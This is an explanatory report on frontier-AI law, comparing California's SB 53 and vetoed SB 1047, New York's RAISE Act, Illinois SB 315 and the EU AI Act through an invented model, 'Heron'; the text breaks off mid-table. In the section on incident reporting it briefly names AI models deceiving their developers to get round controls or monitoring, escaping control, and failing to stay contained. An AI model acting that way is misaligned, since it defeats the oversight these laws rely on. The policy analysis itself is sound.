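# Can transparency and process duties restrain the release of dangerous AI without prohibitions?

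## What counts as restraint, and the kinds of rule that might produce it

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI with its GPT series or Anthropic with Claude. Release, also called deployment, means making a model available to people outside the company. Such a model can be dangerous because it may help a user break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, or because its developer may lose control of it. Several governments have responded with laws on frontier AI. Most of these laws require developers to test their models, write down how they handle the risks, publish some of this information and report serious incidents, but they let the developers decide whether to release a model.

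A law that leaves the release decision with the developer can still change what the developer knows about its model, what outsiders know about it, and the consequences of making a false statement. It cannot stop a developer that has met every duty and still wants to release the model. The dispute is about how much this limit matters.

### How California dropped its prohibition

In 2023 OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and international rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS. In February 2024 California's legislature took up SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. Its central clause would have forbidden developers to release a very large model, or put it to ordinary use, if doing so posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, which included mass casualties from weapons or cyberattacks.

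Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it selected models by size and cost, which would leave smaller dangerous models unregulated while giving the public "a false sense of security", and that it held large models to strict standards even for basic tasks. He did not argue in the message against a state forbidding a dangerous release.

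Wiener's next bill, SB 53, dropped the prohibition anyway. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks, issue a report with each new model, and report incidents to the state. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the approach as "governance by transparency rather than direct constraint". The European Union's duties on general-purpose models had begun to apply in August 2025, and New York's governor signed a law similar to California's that December.

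CSIS sees a pattern in the American bills, in which the most demanding failed and those that mirrored what companies already did became law. This is evidence of what legislatures could pass, but little evidence of which rules work. *California’s Disclosure Gambit*, a sharp critique of SB 53 from Stanford Law School, attributes the loss of the prohibition to politics.

### Five kinds of rule

Scholars of regulation sort rules by the stage of a company's work they govern. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, divided that work into planning, acting and output. A regulator can tell a company how to plan, which technology to use, or what results it must achieve or avoid. Most of the debate over frontier AI is about whether to regulate planning or results, with the added question of who checks compliance and when.

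A **transparency duty** is a legal duty to publish information or give it to an authority. A **process duty** is a legal duty to carry out a procedure, such as a risk assessment, but not to reach a particular result. Coglianese and Lazer treat disclosure that aims to change a company's behaviour as an elementary form of process duty, which is reasonable, since a company has to gather information before it can disclose any. But disclosure needs someone outside the company who can act on what it publishes, whereas a procedure can change the minds of the staff who carry it out even if no outsider sees the result.

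A **substantive standard** forbids release when the risk exceeds a stated level, whatever procedure the developer followed. SB 1047 is the prime example. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) forbids release at "unreasonable risk" but sets no passing score, and the developer chooses the tests and makes the first assessment. Stanford Law School describes the prohibition as covering models that failed defined safety tests, which is stricter than the text.

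A **licence** is permission that a developer must obtain from an authority before release. *Certified Safe* (2024) makes a detailed proposal for licensing frontier AI, modelled on American regulation of aircraft and medicines. In both industries, a company may not market a product until the regulator approves it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety.

A **reserve power** lets an authority order a developer to restrict or withdraw a particular model. The United States government used one on 12 June 2026, when an export-control directive barred non-citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result an "arbitrary, post-hoc system", but agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe releases.

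| Kind of rule | Who decides on release | Who must prove what | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency duty | The developer | The developer must disclose what the law lists; nobody has to prove the model safe | The model goes out |
| Process duty | The developer | The developer must show that it followed the procedure | The model goes out once the procedure is complete |
| Substantive standard | The developer first, a court later | The enforcing authority must prove that the risk was over the limit | The model goes out, lawfully or not |
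| Licence | The authority | The developer must prove that the model is safe enough | The model stays in |
| Reserve power | The developer, until the authority steps in | The authority must justify its order | The model goes out and stays out |

The last column shows how the licence differs from every other kind of rule, though a detail of drafting can remove the difference. *Certified Safe* recounts that the American drug law of 1938 gave the regulator only 60 days to refuse a new medicine. Under a deadline like that, a product is permitted if the regulator doesn't respond, so the licence is close to a reserve power with a time limit.

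Actual laws mix these kinds of rule. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it writes for itself. A developer whose framework promises no release above some threshold has therefore set its own substantive standard, though it may later rewrite it. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) favour process duties over fixed prohibitions for AI generally, arguing that the technology is too varied and changes too fast for a regulator to specify the right outcomes in advance. But they accept that riskier systems may call for a regulator to approve the company's risk-management plan, which is a step towards a licence.

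Officials and their critics also dispute which kind of rule the United States now has. An executive order of June 2026 set up a "voluntary framework" for government review of frontier models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that the order creates no mandatory licence and that the administration could not lawfully have imposed one without a statute. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". The table suggests that the answer depends on what happens to a model when its developer does not submit it, or submits it and gets no reply. Conner (2026) complains in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration has not published the framework, so outsiders cannot check.

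### One model under all five

Suppose a developer has finished training a model called Heron, and some testers suspect that it can guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen. The company's own team puts the chance that a year of public release leads to a mass-casualty attack at 1 in 10,000. An outside laboratory, working from the same tests, puts it at 1 in 100. The company tolerates 1 in 1,000, so by its own reckoning it may go ahead. (The figures are as invented as the model; real assessments are rarely this crisp.)

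Under a transparency duty like SB 53's, the company must publish a summary of its assessment, the results and the extent to which outsiders took part. It can wait until release day, because the statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), allows publication "before, or concurrently with" deployment. The company will therefore release Heron unless expecting people to read the summary has already made it reconsider.

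A process duty requires the company to revisit its tests, perhaps with a second team or board sign-off. The extra work may move its estimate to 1 in 500, and a company that keeps to its own limit will then hold Heron back. If the estimate doesn't change, the company has met its duty and may release Heron.

If the law itself forbids release when the risk is above 1 in 1,000, the company's opinion no longer settles whether a release is lawful. But the company doesn't need anyone's approval before releasing. The attorney general has to persuade a court that the outside laboratory is right, either to get an injunction beforehand or to collect a penalty afterwards. SB 1047 would have allowed the attorney general to seek both.

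Under a licence, the company must persuade the authority to allow the release. It will probably fail if a respectable laboratory puts the risk at 1 in 100, and Heron's release will be delayed. Under a reserve power, the company releases Heron unless the authority learns of the disagreement, sides with the laboratory and acts in time. If the company has let the public download the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model, an order to withdraw it won't remove the copies people already have.

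The evidence is the same in all five cases. When honest estimates differ a hundredfold, whoever carries the burden of proof tends to lose, so the choice of rule largely determines the outcome before anyone has examined Heron. This can lead to mistakes in either direction. If the company's team was right, the licensing rule has kept a harmless and perhaps useful model off the market.

### Degrees of restraint, and harm before release

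Restraint here means that a developer responds to a model's risks by delaying the release, limiting it to some users, adding safeguards, or cancelling it. Postponing a launch because of a shortage of computer chips does not count.

The four degrees of restraint cannot be ranked neatly, because each deals with a different danger. A delay helps only if someone uses the time, for instance to repair the software flaws that a model has learned to exploit. Limited access reduces the number of people who could misuse the model. Anthropic chose this for Mythos in April 2026, when it gave the model to a small group of partners under a programme called Project Glasswing. Added safeguards, such as filters that block questions about pathogens, let everyone use the model but limit what they can do with it, and their value depends on how hard they are to get round. Cancellation is the strictest, but a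 cancelled model still exists on the developer's computers, and the developer's staff may go on using it.

That last point is why the question includes a company's internal use of its own models. A thief can steal the weights of a model that no customer has used, and a model running on the company's own systems can damage them or use them to reach systems outside. *Certified Safe* puts unsanctioned deployment, including internal deployment, first among the challenges to its own licensing scheme. After a series of failures to contain AI agents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, called for "greater visibility into internal deployments" and mandatory incident reporting.

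The two California bills treat internal use differently. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. For internal use, it requires large developers to describe how they manage the risks and to send the state periodic summaries. SB 1047 would also have prohibited internal use that posed an unreasonable risk, except for training and reasonable evaluation of the model. Even this stricter bill's prohibition would therefore not have covered a model that did harm while its developer was testing it.

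### Would the release have gone ahead anyway?

A duty counts as restraint only if it prevents, delays or changes a release that would otherwise have gone ahead as planned. This is hard to establish because developers have many other reasons to hold back, including the risk of lawsuits, damage to their reputation, nervous customers, their staff's own fear of what they have built, and informal pressure from the government.

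The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shows the difficulty of attributing restraint to a particular rule. On 26 June 2026 the company confirmed that it would at first offer the model only to a limited number of organisations that the federal government had vetted. It did so under pressure from the Trump administration, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), and said that it did not think such a process should "become the long-term default". This was restraint, but nothing in RANE's account suggests that SB 53, which was already law, played a part in the decision. It would therefore be wrong to count GPT-5.6 as a success for disclosure law.

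Good conduct that began before a law is not evidence that the law works. Brookings notes that much of SB 53 codifies what the major companies already claimed to do, so a developer that tested its models carefully in 2024 and does the same in 2026 may not be doing so because of the statute. But a duty may also have effects that are hard to detect. A developer that expects to publish its test results may add a safeguard months before launch, and outsiders then see only an uneventful release. Better evidence would be a company document that names the duty as a reason, a change of plan straight after a required test, or a difference in behaviour between developers that a law covers and similar ones that it does not.

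Some causes also work in sequence. If a mandatory report alerts an authority, which then orders the model off the market, both steps were needed to stop the release. Such a case supports having both reporting duties and the power to order a withdrawal, but it does not show that reports alone are enough.

### The two theses

- **The duties thesis:** transparency and process duties can halt dangerous releases even where no law forbids release and no authority can refuse or reverse it.
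- **The prohibition thesis:** only a licence requirement or a prohibition can stop a confident developer, meaning one whose own assessment puts the risk of a release low enough to accept, whether or not it is right.

A substantive standard counts as a prohibition, and so does an order under a reserve power, which forbids the release of one model.

Hardly anyone should defend either thesis in its strongest form. If the first means that duties always stop a dangerous release, a single failure refutes it. Coglianese and Crum, who favour such duties, concede that good results are "never guaranteed". California's legislature did not claim otherwise, finding in SB 53 that safety "will depend in part" on developers taking due care. If the second means that duties never stop a confident developer, a single documented counterexample refutes it.

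The weaker readings are the ones worth arguing over. On these, the question is whether duties halt dangerous releases often enough for the public to rely on them, or fail so often with confident developers that the public needs something else. The success rate needed depends on the harm. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic when a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage. A rule that kept nine in ten faulty toasters off the market would have an excellent record, but stopping nine in ten dangerous AI releases would be a poor one if the tenth could cause an epidemic.

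The theses also concern different groups, so both could be true. Duties might restrain careless developers, who had not looked for dangers, but do little about confident ones, who looked and were satisfied. It therefore matters when confidence is measured. If "confident" describes a developer that no test result or public criticism could influence, the prohibition thesis is true by definition. It becomes an empirical claim if confidence means the developer's view before the duty has had any effect. The company was ready to release Heron, and the question is whether anything short of a legal bar would have changed its mind or made it hold back anyway.

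AI companies differ on whether regulation should include the power to stop a release. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that governments should have the legal authority to block dangerous releases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's proposal, published eight days earlier, under which an evaluator examines the model but cannot stop its release.

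## What the California, New York and EU laws require of developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, and none forbids a developer to release a model after a bad test result. The European Union's AI Act has no such rule either. The voluntary code that accompanies it does, though it leaves the judgment to the developer. The American laws contain one clause that can make a bad test result a legal obstacle to release, but only if the developer has itself written the restriction.

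### Whom SB 53 covers

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the wording in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier model is one whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Anyone who has trained such a model, or begun to, is a frontier developer. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

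Companies seldom publish how much computing they used to train their models, and commentators have disagreed about whether any current model exceeds the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A rough calculation suggests that the leading ones do. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs roughly 400 trillion operations a second in training. A hundred thousand of them would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days, and Elon Musk's company xAI had a cluster of that size in 2024.

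The companies also behave as if the law applies to them. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. A spokesperson told Fortune that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026), which suggests that the company considers itself covered. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names both Anthropic and OpenAI as subject to the Illinois act, which uses the same two thresholds. It is safe to treat the flagship models of the leading American developers as covered. A capable model that was cheap to train may not be, because SB 53 keeps the kind of size test that Newsom criticised when he vetoed SB 1047.

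Only frontier developers above the revenue threshold must assess catastrophic risk. Those below it must still report incidents and publish a short notice with each model, giving details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. The clause on fines mentions only large developers, so a smaller one that ignored these duties would face no fine under the act.

SB 53 also covers a narrow set of dangers. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage, and it must arise in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. On this wording, a model that helps a hacker who directs it closely poses no catastrophic risk under the cyberattack heading, however much damage the hacker does.

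### A stop rule that the developer writes

SB 53 mainly requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the safeguards for each threshold, the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased weights, and how the company reviews its assessments when deciding whether to deploy.

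The act requires only that the developer describe how it "approaches" these subjects. It does not set thresholds or specify what must happen when a model crosses one. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), in its September analysis of the bill, called this "a very light-touch approach" and noted that the bill prescribed no particular standards for the disclosures.

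The words "comply with" turn what used to be voluntary promises in a developer's framework into enforceable rules. Suppose the makers of Heron, the invented model from the previous section, write their risk limit of 1 in 1,000 into their framework. California did not choose that figure, but once the framework is in place, releasing Heron after assessing its risk at 1 in 500 would violate California law, and the attorney general could sue.

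The rule covers only what is in the framework. If the company's own estimate is 1 in 10,000, it may release Heron even if the outside laboratory disagrees, unless the framework gives outsiders' estimates some weight. If the framework requires only that senior staff consider the test results, it contains no stop rule to break. Developers therefore have an incentive to make weaker promises, because the firmest promise carries the most legal risk.

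A developer can also rewrite its framework. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, and nobody has to approve either. Heron's developer could therefore respond to an estimate of 1 in 500 by raising its limit to 1 in 100, releasing the model, and publishing the new limit and its justification afterwards. An attorney general might argue that the published version binds the company until a new one replaces it, since the company must comply with the framework it publishes, but the 30-day allowance suggests that a change can take effect before it is published.

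A company that rewrites its framework could hardly pretend that the old limit still stood, because on release day it must publish a summary of its assessments and of the other steps it took to fulfil the framework. Its justification would be on record for journalists, customers and future plaintiffs. A company that cares about its reputation may decide against rewriting for that reason, but the law leaves the choice to the company.

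The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute suggests that a developer may also avoid a commitment by interpreting it narrowly. According to the watchdog, OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself once the model counted as high-risk for hacking. OpenAI read the passage as covering only models that could also work alone for long periods. A court can settle such a disagreement, but the company has an advantage in arguing what the rule meant because it wrote the rule, and it can word the next version more loosely.

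SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the minimum revenue for a large developer. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to the Assembly committee. The act doesn't specify whether a release that continues for months is one violation or many. Its penalty section provides only for fines, not for an injunction to halt a release that violates the developer's framework. The attorney general may be able to seek an injunction under California's general law against unlawful business practices, since SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place.

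### What developers must report, and to whom

SB 53's other duties concern information. When a large developer publishes risk summaries with a new model, it may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what it removed and keep the full text for five years. The company would fully satisfy the reporting duty by publishing a report that said Heron was probably dangerous and that it was releasing the model anyway.

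SB 1047 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them. SB 53 has no such requirement, so a reader of the summary can learn the company's conclusions but cannot check them.

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The public cannot see the summaries. The Assembly committee lists this secrecy among the concessions that legislators made to the bill's opponents, since an earlier version would have made the assessments public. The act expressly lets officials pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but that clause does not mention these summaries. The act also gives the office no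 power to intervene if a summary is alarming.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
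- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

Only the last of these can occur before anyone is harmed. Legislators had narrowed the list while considering the bill, and the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 would test how much it leaves out. A report of harm from a released model cannot prevent that release. At most, it can affect the next one or persuade the company to withdraw the model.

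SB 53 also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. Large developers may not make such statements about whether they follow their framework. The ban exempts good-faith statements that were "reasonable under the circumstances".

Under this exception, the makers of Heron can publish a risk estimate of 1 in 10,000 without breaking the law, even if it turns out to be wrong by a factor of a hundred, as long as they sincerely believe it and have decent grounds for it. If they had read the outside laboratory's estimate and ignored it, they might struggle to show that their own was reasonable. Even then, the violation would lie in the statement, which the company could correct while leaving Heron on the market.

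### Employees who disagree with the company

The whistleblower rules deal most directly with cases where staff doubt a company's confident judgment. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer may not silence or punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior that it has violated the act. They have the same protection when they report a reasonable belief that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" through a catastrophic risk.

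A warning of danger is therefore protected even if the company has broken no rule. A tester who believes that Heron's risk is 1 in 100 can go to the attorney general even if the company has fully followed its framework. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and share the disclosures every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused in them.

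An employee who suffers retaliation for speaking up can sue. Once the employee has shown that speaking up contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway. While the case is pending, a court can temporarily order the company to stop retaliating. This protection is unusually strong compared with the rest of SB 53, whose own penalty clause gives courts no power to stop the release that worried the employee.

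The protection covers few people, though. An engineer who works on something else and comes across a danger is not covered, although California's general whistleblower law still covers reports of law-breaking. The enacted text protects only employees, and the Assembly committee lists the removal of contractors among the bill's late changes. *California's SB 53*, a guide to the act by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, nonetheless lists contractors as protected. Their exclusion leaves a gap because developers often bring in outsiders to test their models.

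The attorney general also has limited options after a warning. For a violation, the attorney general can seek a fine. If the tester has reported a danger but no violation, SB 53 lets the attorney general pass the report to the governor, the legislature or federal officials, who may have powers of their own.

### The clause that California and New York gave up

Two bills would have gone further by banning the use or release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk": SB 1047 and the similar RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education), which New York's legislature passed in June 2025. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk" of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. Deployment included the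 company's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance.

Under either clause, the makers of Heron could have broken the law by releasing the model even if they had tested it conscientiously and sincerely judged it safe, a case that no duty in SB 53 covers.

Neither bill said how much risk was unreasonable. For the related duty to take reasonable care, SB 1047 told courts to consider the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how rigorously it investigated the risk, and how all this compared with other developers of similarly powerful models. A court would probably have used the same evidence to judge whether a risk was unreasonable. That would have helped careful developers and made common industry practice part of the standard. The Future of Privacy Forum lists New York's ban under "strict liability", which means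 liability without fault. That overstates the ban, because a developer could always argue that the risk was reasonable.

SB 1047's penalties were also heavier. A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could bring a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum fines would be $10 million and $30 million, the same amounts that New York wrote into the RAISE Act as fixed maximums. Both bills let the attorney general seek an injunction.

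Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, having already agreed with legislators to amend it. In her memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The objection has some force against the bill's standard of unreasonable risk, which sets no numerical threshold for developers to meet. But the amendment removed that standard instead of making it more precise.

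The original act was to take effect on 19 March 2026, the ninetieth day after it became law. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York therefore seems to have formally had a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases for about a week.

### What remains in New York

The amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, replaces the first version with text very close to SB 53 (New York State Senate, 2026). Both laws have the same thresholds, the same ten subjects for the framework, the same 30-day deadline for publishing changes and the same exception for statements made in good faith. The amended act sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, a tenth of the original amounts. It also removes the power to seek an injunction.

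New York is stricter in a few respects. Developers must describe their approach "in detail" and report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The law creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. A developer needs this office's agreement to set its own timetable for reporting on internal use. The office can share those reports with other government bodies and write rules requiring further disclosures, so the transparency duties may grow without a new statute.

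In New York, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file and a payment towards the office's costs. The statement must list the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, but it need not cover what the model can do. The act gives the office no power to refuse a statement because the model is dangerous, so the requirement is not a safety licence. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year.

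New York's amended act has no whistleblower section. Employees there have to rely on the state's general labour law, which already protects those who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

### Illinois adds an auditor

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) counts it as the third state law on "the same core regulatory template". The Illinois law has California's thresholds and New York's fines and 72-hour deadline. From January 2027, it also requires a disclosure statement like New York's. Its whistleblower section closely follows California's but leaves out the special rules on the burden of proof and temporary court orders.

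The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a yearly independent audit, the first in any American state's AI law according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. SB 1047 had included one, and an early version of SB 53 would have introduced one in 2030. The Illinois audits and the duty to have a safety framework both begin on 1 January 2028.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees the unredacted documents and examines the developer's internal controls. It then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks and reports, and describes any material deviations. Within 30 days of receiving this report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of it.

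The auditor checks whether the company did what the law and its own framework required. The act does not tell the auditor to decide whether Heron is safe enough to release, and a yearly audit may well come months after the launch. If the framework allows Heron's release at a risk of 1 in 100, a correct audit will find that the company complied. The Washington Examiner describes the law as enabling independent inspections of AI systems, which makes the audit sound more thorough than it is.

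Companies still write their own stop rules and can change them, but audits make the rules harder to evade. In California, an outsider who suspects that a company broke its framework has to rely on published summaries or a whistleblower. In Illinois, an auditor with access to the full file must check for deviations every year and report them in writing, and the attorney general can request the report.

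### The EU's duty to mitigate

The EU's AI Act applies to more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue. The developer may try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Systemic risk is also broader than catastrophic risk in SB 53. It includes serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, with no minimum number of deaths.

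Article 55 of the act requires developers of such models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Developers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure.

Article 55's duty to mitigate goes beyond anything in SB 53 because it requires developers to act on a risk as well as describe it. If the makers of Heron found a serious risk, took no measures and released the model, they would probably be in breach. But Article 55 does not say how much risk may remain after mitigation, and it does not require approval before release. A developer that adds some filters and judges the remaining risk tolerable could argue that it complied. The Commission and, ultimately, the EU's courts would decide whether it had.

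The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, covers much of this in more detail. Independent experts drafted it, and developers can sign it to show that they meet their duties under the act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories commit to examining at least four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each danger, they set criteria in advance for judging whether the risk is acceptable, justify those criteria and allow a safety margin.

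The code then requires every signatory to apply the criteria and to continue developing, market or use the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, the signatory must reduce the risks before proceeding and, where necessary, withhold, restrict or withdraw the model. SB 53 lets a developer write a framework without any such commitment.

The signatory still decides whether the risk is acceptable. The makers of Heron would find the risk within their own limit and proceed. The code makes this harder to do carelessly. It generally calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, and the signatory must give its framework and a report on the model to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for the act. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market. A signatory can revise its criteria, but must record why and send the new framework to the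 AI Office within five business days.

The code also sets deadlines for a first report of a serious incident, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. The EU's general whistleblower directive protects employees who report breaches of the AI Act.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. Article 55 binds every developer of a model with systemic risk on the EU market, whether or not it signed the code. A developer that has not signed must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. It can write its own method for deciding when to stop, or argue that it needs none.

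The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation. The code is voluntary, so the fine is for breaching the act, but the Commission may consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets the amount. The act allows these fines from 2 August 2026, though developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market in August 2025 into compliance. Articles 91 to 93 also let the Commission demand information, evaluate a model and have it restricted or withdrawn.

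| Law | Main duties | Trigger | Maximum sanction | Does a bad result forbid release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Safety protocol, tests, yearly audit, no release at unreasonable risk | Training above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%; injunction | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable |
| RAISE Act, first text (replaced) | Safety protocol, test records, no release at unreasonable risk | Developer with a model above 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million spent on training compute | $10 million, then $30 million; injunction | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable |
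| SB 53 | Framework, release reports, internal-use summaries, incident reports | 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation | Only if the developer's own framework says so |
| RAISE Act, amended (from 2027) | As SB 53, plus registration | As SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million | Only if the developer's own framework says so |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027; framework and audit from 2028) | As SB 53, plus registration and yearly audit | As SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million | Only if the developer's own framework says so |
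| AI Act, Article 55 | Evaluate, mitigate, report incidents, secure the model | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Not expressly; release without mitigation may be a breach |
| EU Code of Practice | Framework, acceptance criteria, model report, outside evaluation | Signature | None of its own; fines come under the AI Act | Yes, if the developer itself finds the risk unacceptable |

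## How disclosure could stop a release, step by step

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 doesn't require a developer that finds a catastrophic risk to mitigate it. Those who still expect disclosure to stop dangerous releases think that publication, or the prospect of it, can convince a developer that a release is against its own interests.

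### Six links

*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes a cycle through which disclosure laws change behaviour. A law makes a company reveal facts, people outside the company act on them, and the company responds to protect its sales or reputation. Restaurants in Los Angeles County, for example, must display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. Diners avoid restaurants with a C, and the lost sales give managers a reason to clean their kitchens.

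For the release of an AI model, the same argument needs six links:

1. The duty produces information.
2. The information reaches someone.
3. That person can interpret it.
4. That person can impose a cost on the developer.
5. The cost arrives before the release.
6. The cost outweighs the gain from releasing.

Any of these steps can fail. A duty produces no new information if the company restates what it has already announced, or changes its method so that the figures improve but the danger doesn't. Some manufacturers cut their reported toxic emissions by changing how they estimated them. Information can also be filed where almost nobody reads it, as may happen to California's confidential summaries of internal use.

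Readers may misunderstand the disclosures they see. Factories reported their toxic chemicals in pounds, and journalists treated the totals as a measure of danger and wrote about the "worst polluters". This encouraged managers to cut total pounds instead of the most poisonous substances. A model's score on a virology test is easy to misread in the same way, because a high score might mean that the model can help a terrorist or only that it can recall textbook material.

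Some readers of a disclosure understand the danger but can do nothing about it. Fung and colleagues argue that labels on hazardous substances at work had little effect, partly because workers had few other jobs to go to and little power to change their working conditions.

Disclosure has to work sooner for AI than for restaurants. A restaurant can lose customers for a month, improve, and win them back, and it can do this repeatedly. But SB 53 lets an AI developer publish its disclosures on release day, so a developer that learns from the public's reaction that its model is dangerous learns this too late to stop the release. Disclosure can stop that release only if the developer anticipates the reaction.

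Companies sometimes act in anticipation of disclosure. Fung and colleagues report that manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the public saw the first figures, and that food companies launched healthier products well before nutritional labels became mandatory.

If each of the six steps has an 80% chance of succeeding, independently of the others, all six succeed only 26% of the time. Several channels can operate at once. Three with those odds would give a 60% chance that at least one works if they were independent, but most start from the same report, so a vague report weakens all of those at once.

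The Harvard group grew more sceptical of disclosure laws, or at least blunter about them. The 2004 paper rated several systems highly effective, including the restaurant grades. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, looked at eighteen policies and concluded that such policies are "frequently ineffective or counterproductive". According to Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006), in *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies*, success depends on whether the information becomes part of the everyday decisions of both those who read it and those who must publish it.

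### The developer's sum

The last link, whether the cost outweighs the gain, can be written as a decision rule. A developer releases its model if

*B* > *pH* + *D*

Here *B* is what the developer gains by releasing the model instead of holding it back, *p* is its own estimate of the probability that the release leads to disaster, and *H* is what it would lose in a disaster. *D* is the harm it suffers from disclosure whether or not a disaster happens, such as bad publicity and resignations by researchers.

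A hypothetical developer, more worried than the makers of Heron, expects to gain $2 billion from a release and to lose $50 billion in a disaster. If it puts the probability of disaster at 5%, its expected loss is $2.5 billion. That is more than the expected gain, so it holds the model back, although no law forbids the release and disclosure has cost it nothing. The table shows what happens when its probability estimate or the cost of disclosure changes.

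| Developer's own probability (*p*) | Expected loss (*pH*) | Cost of disclosure (*D*) | Total against a gain of $2 billion | Decision |
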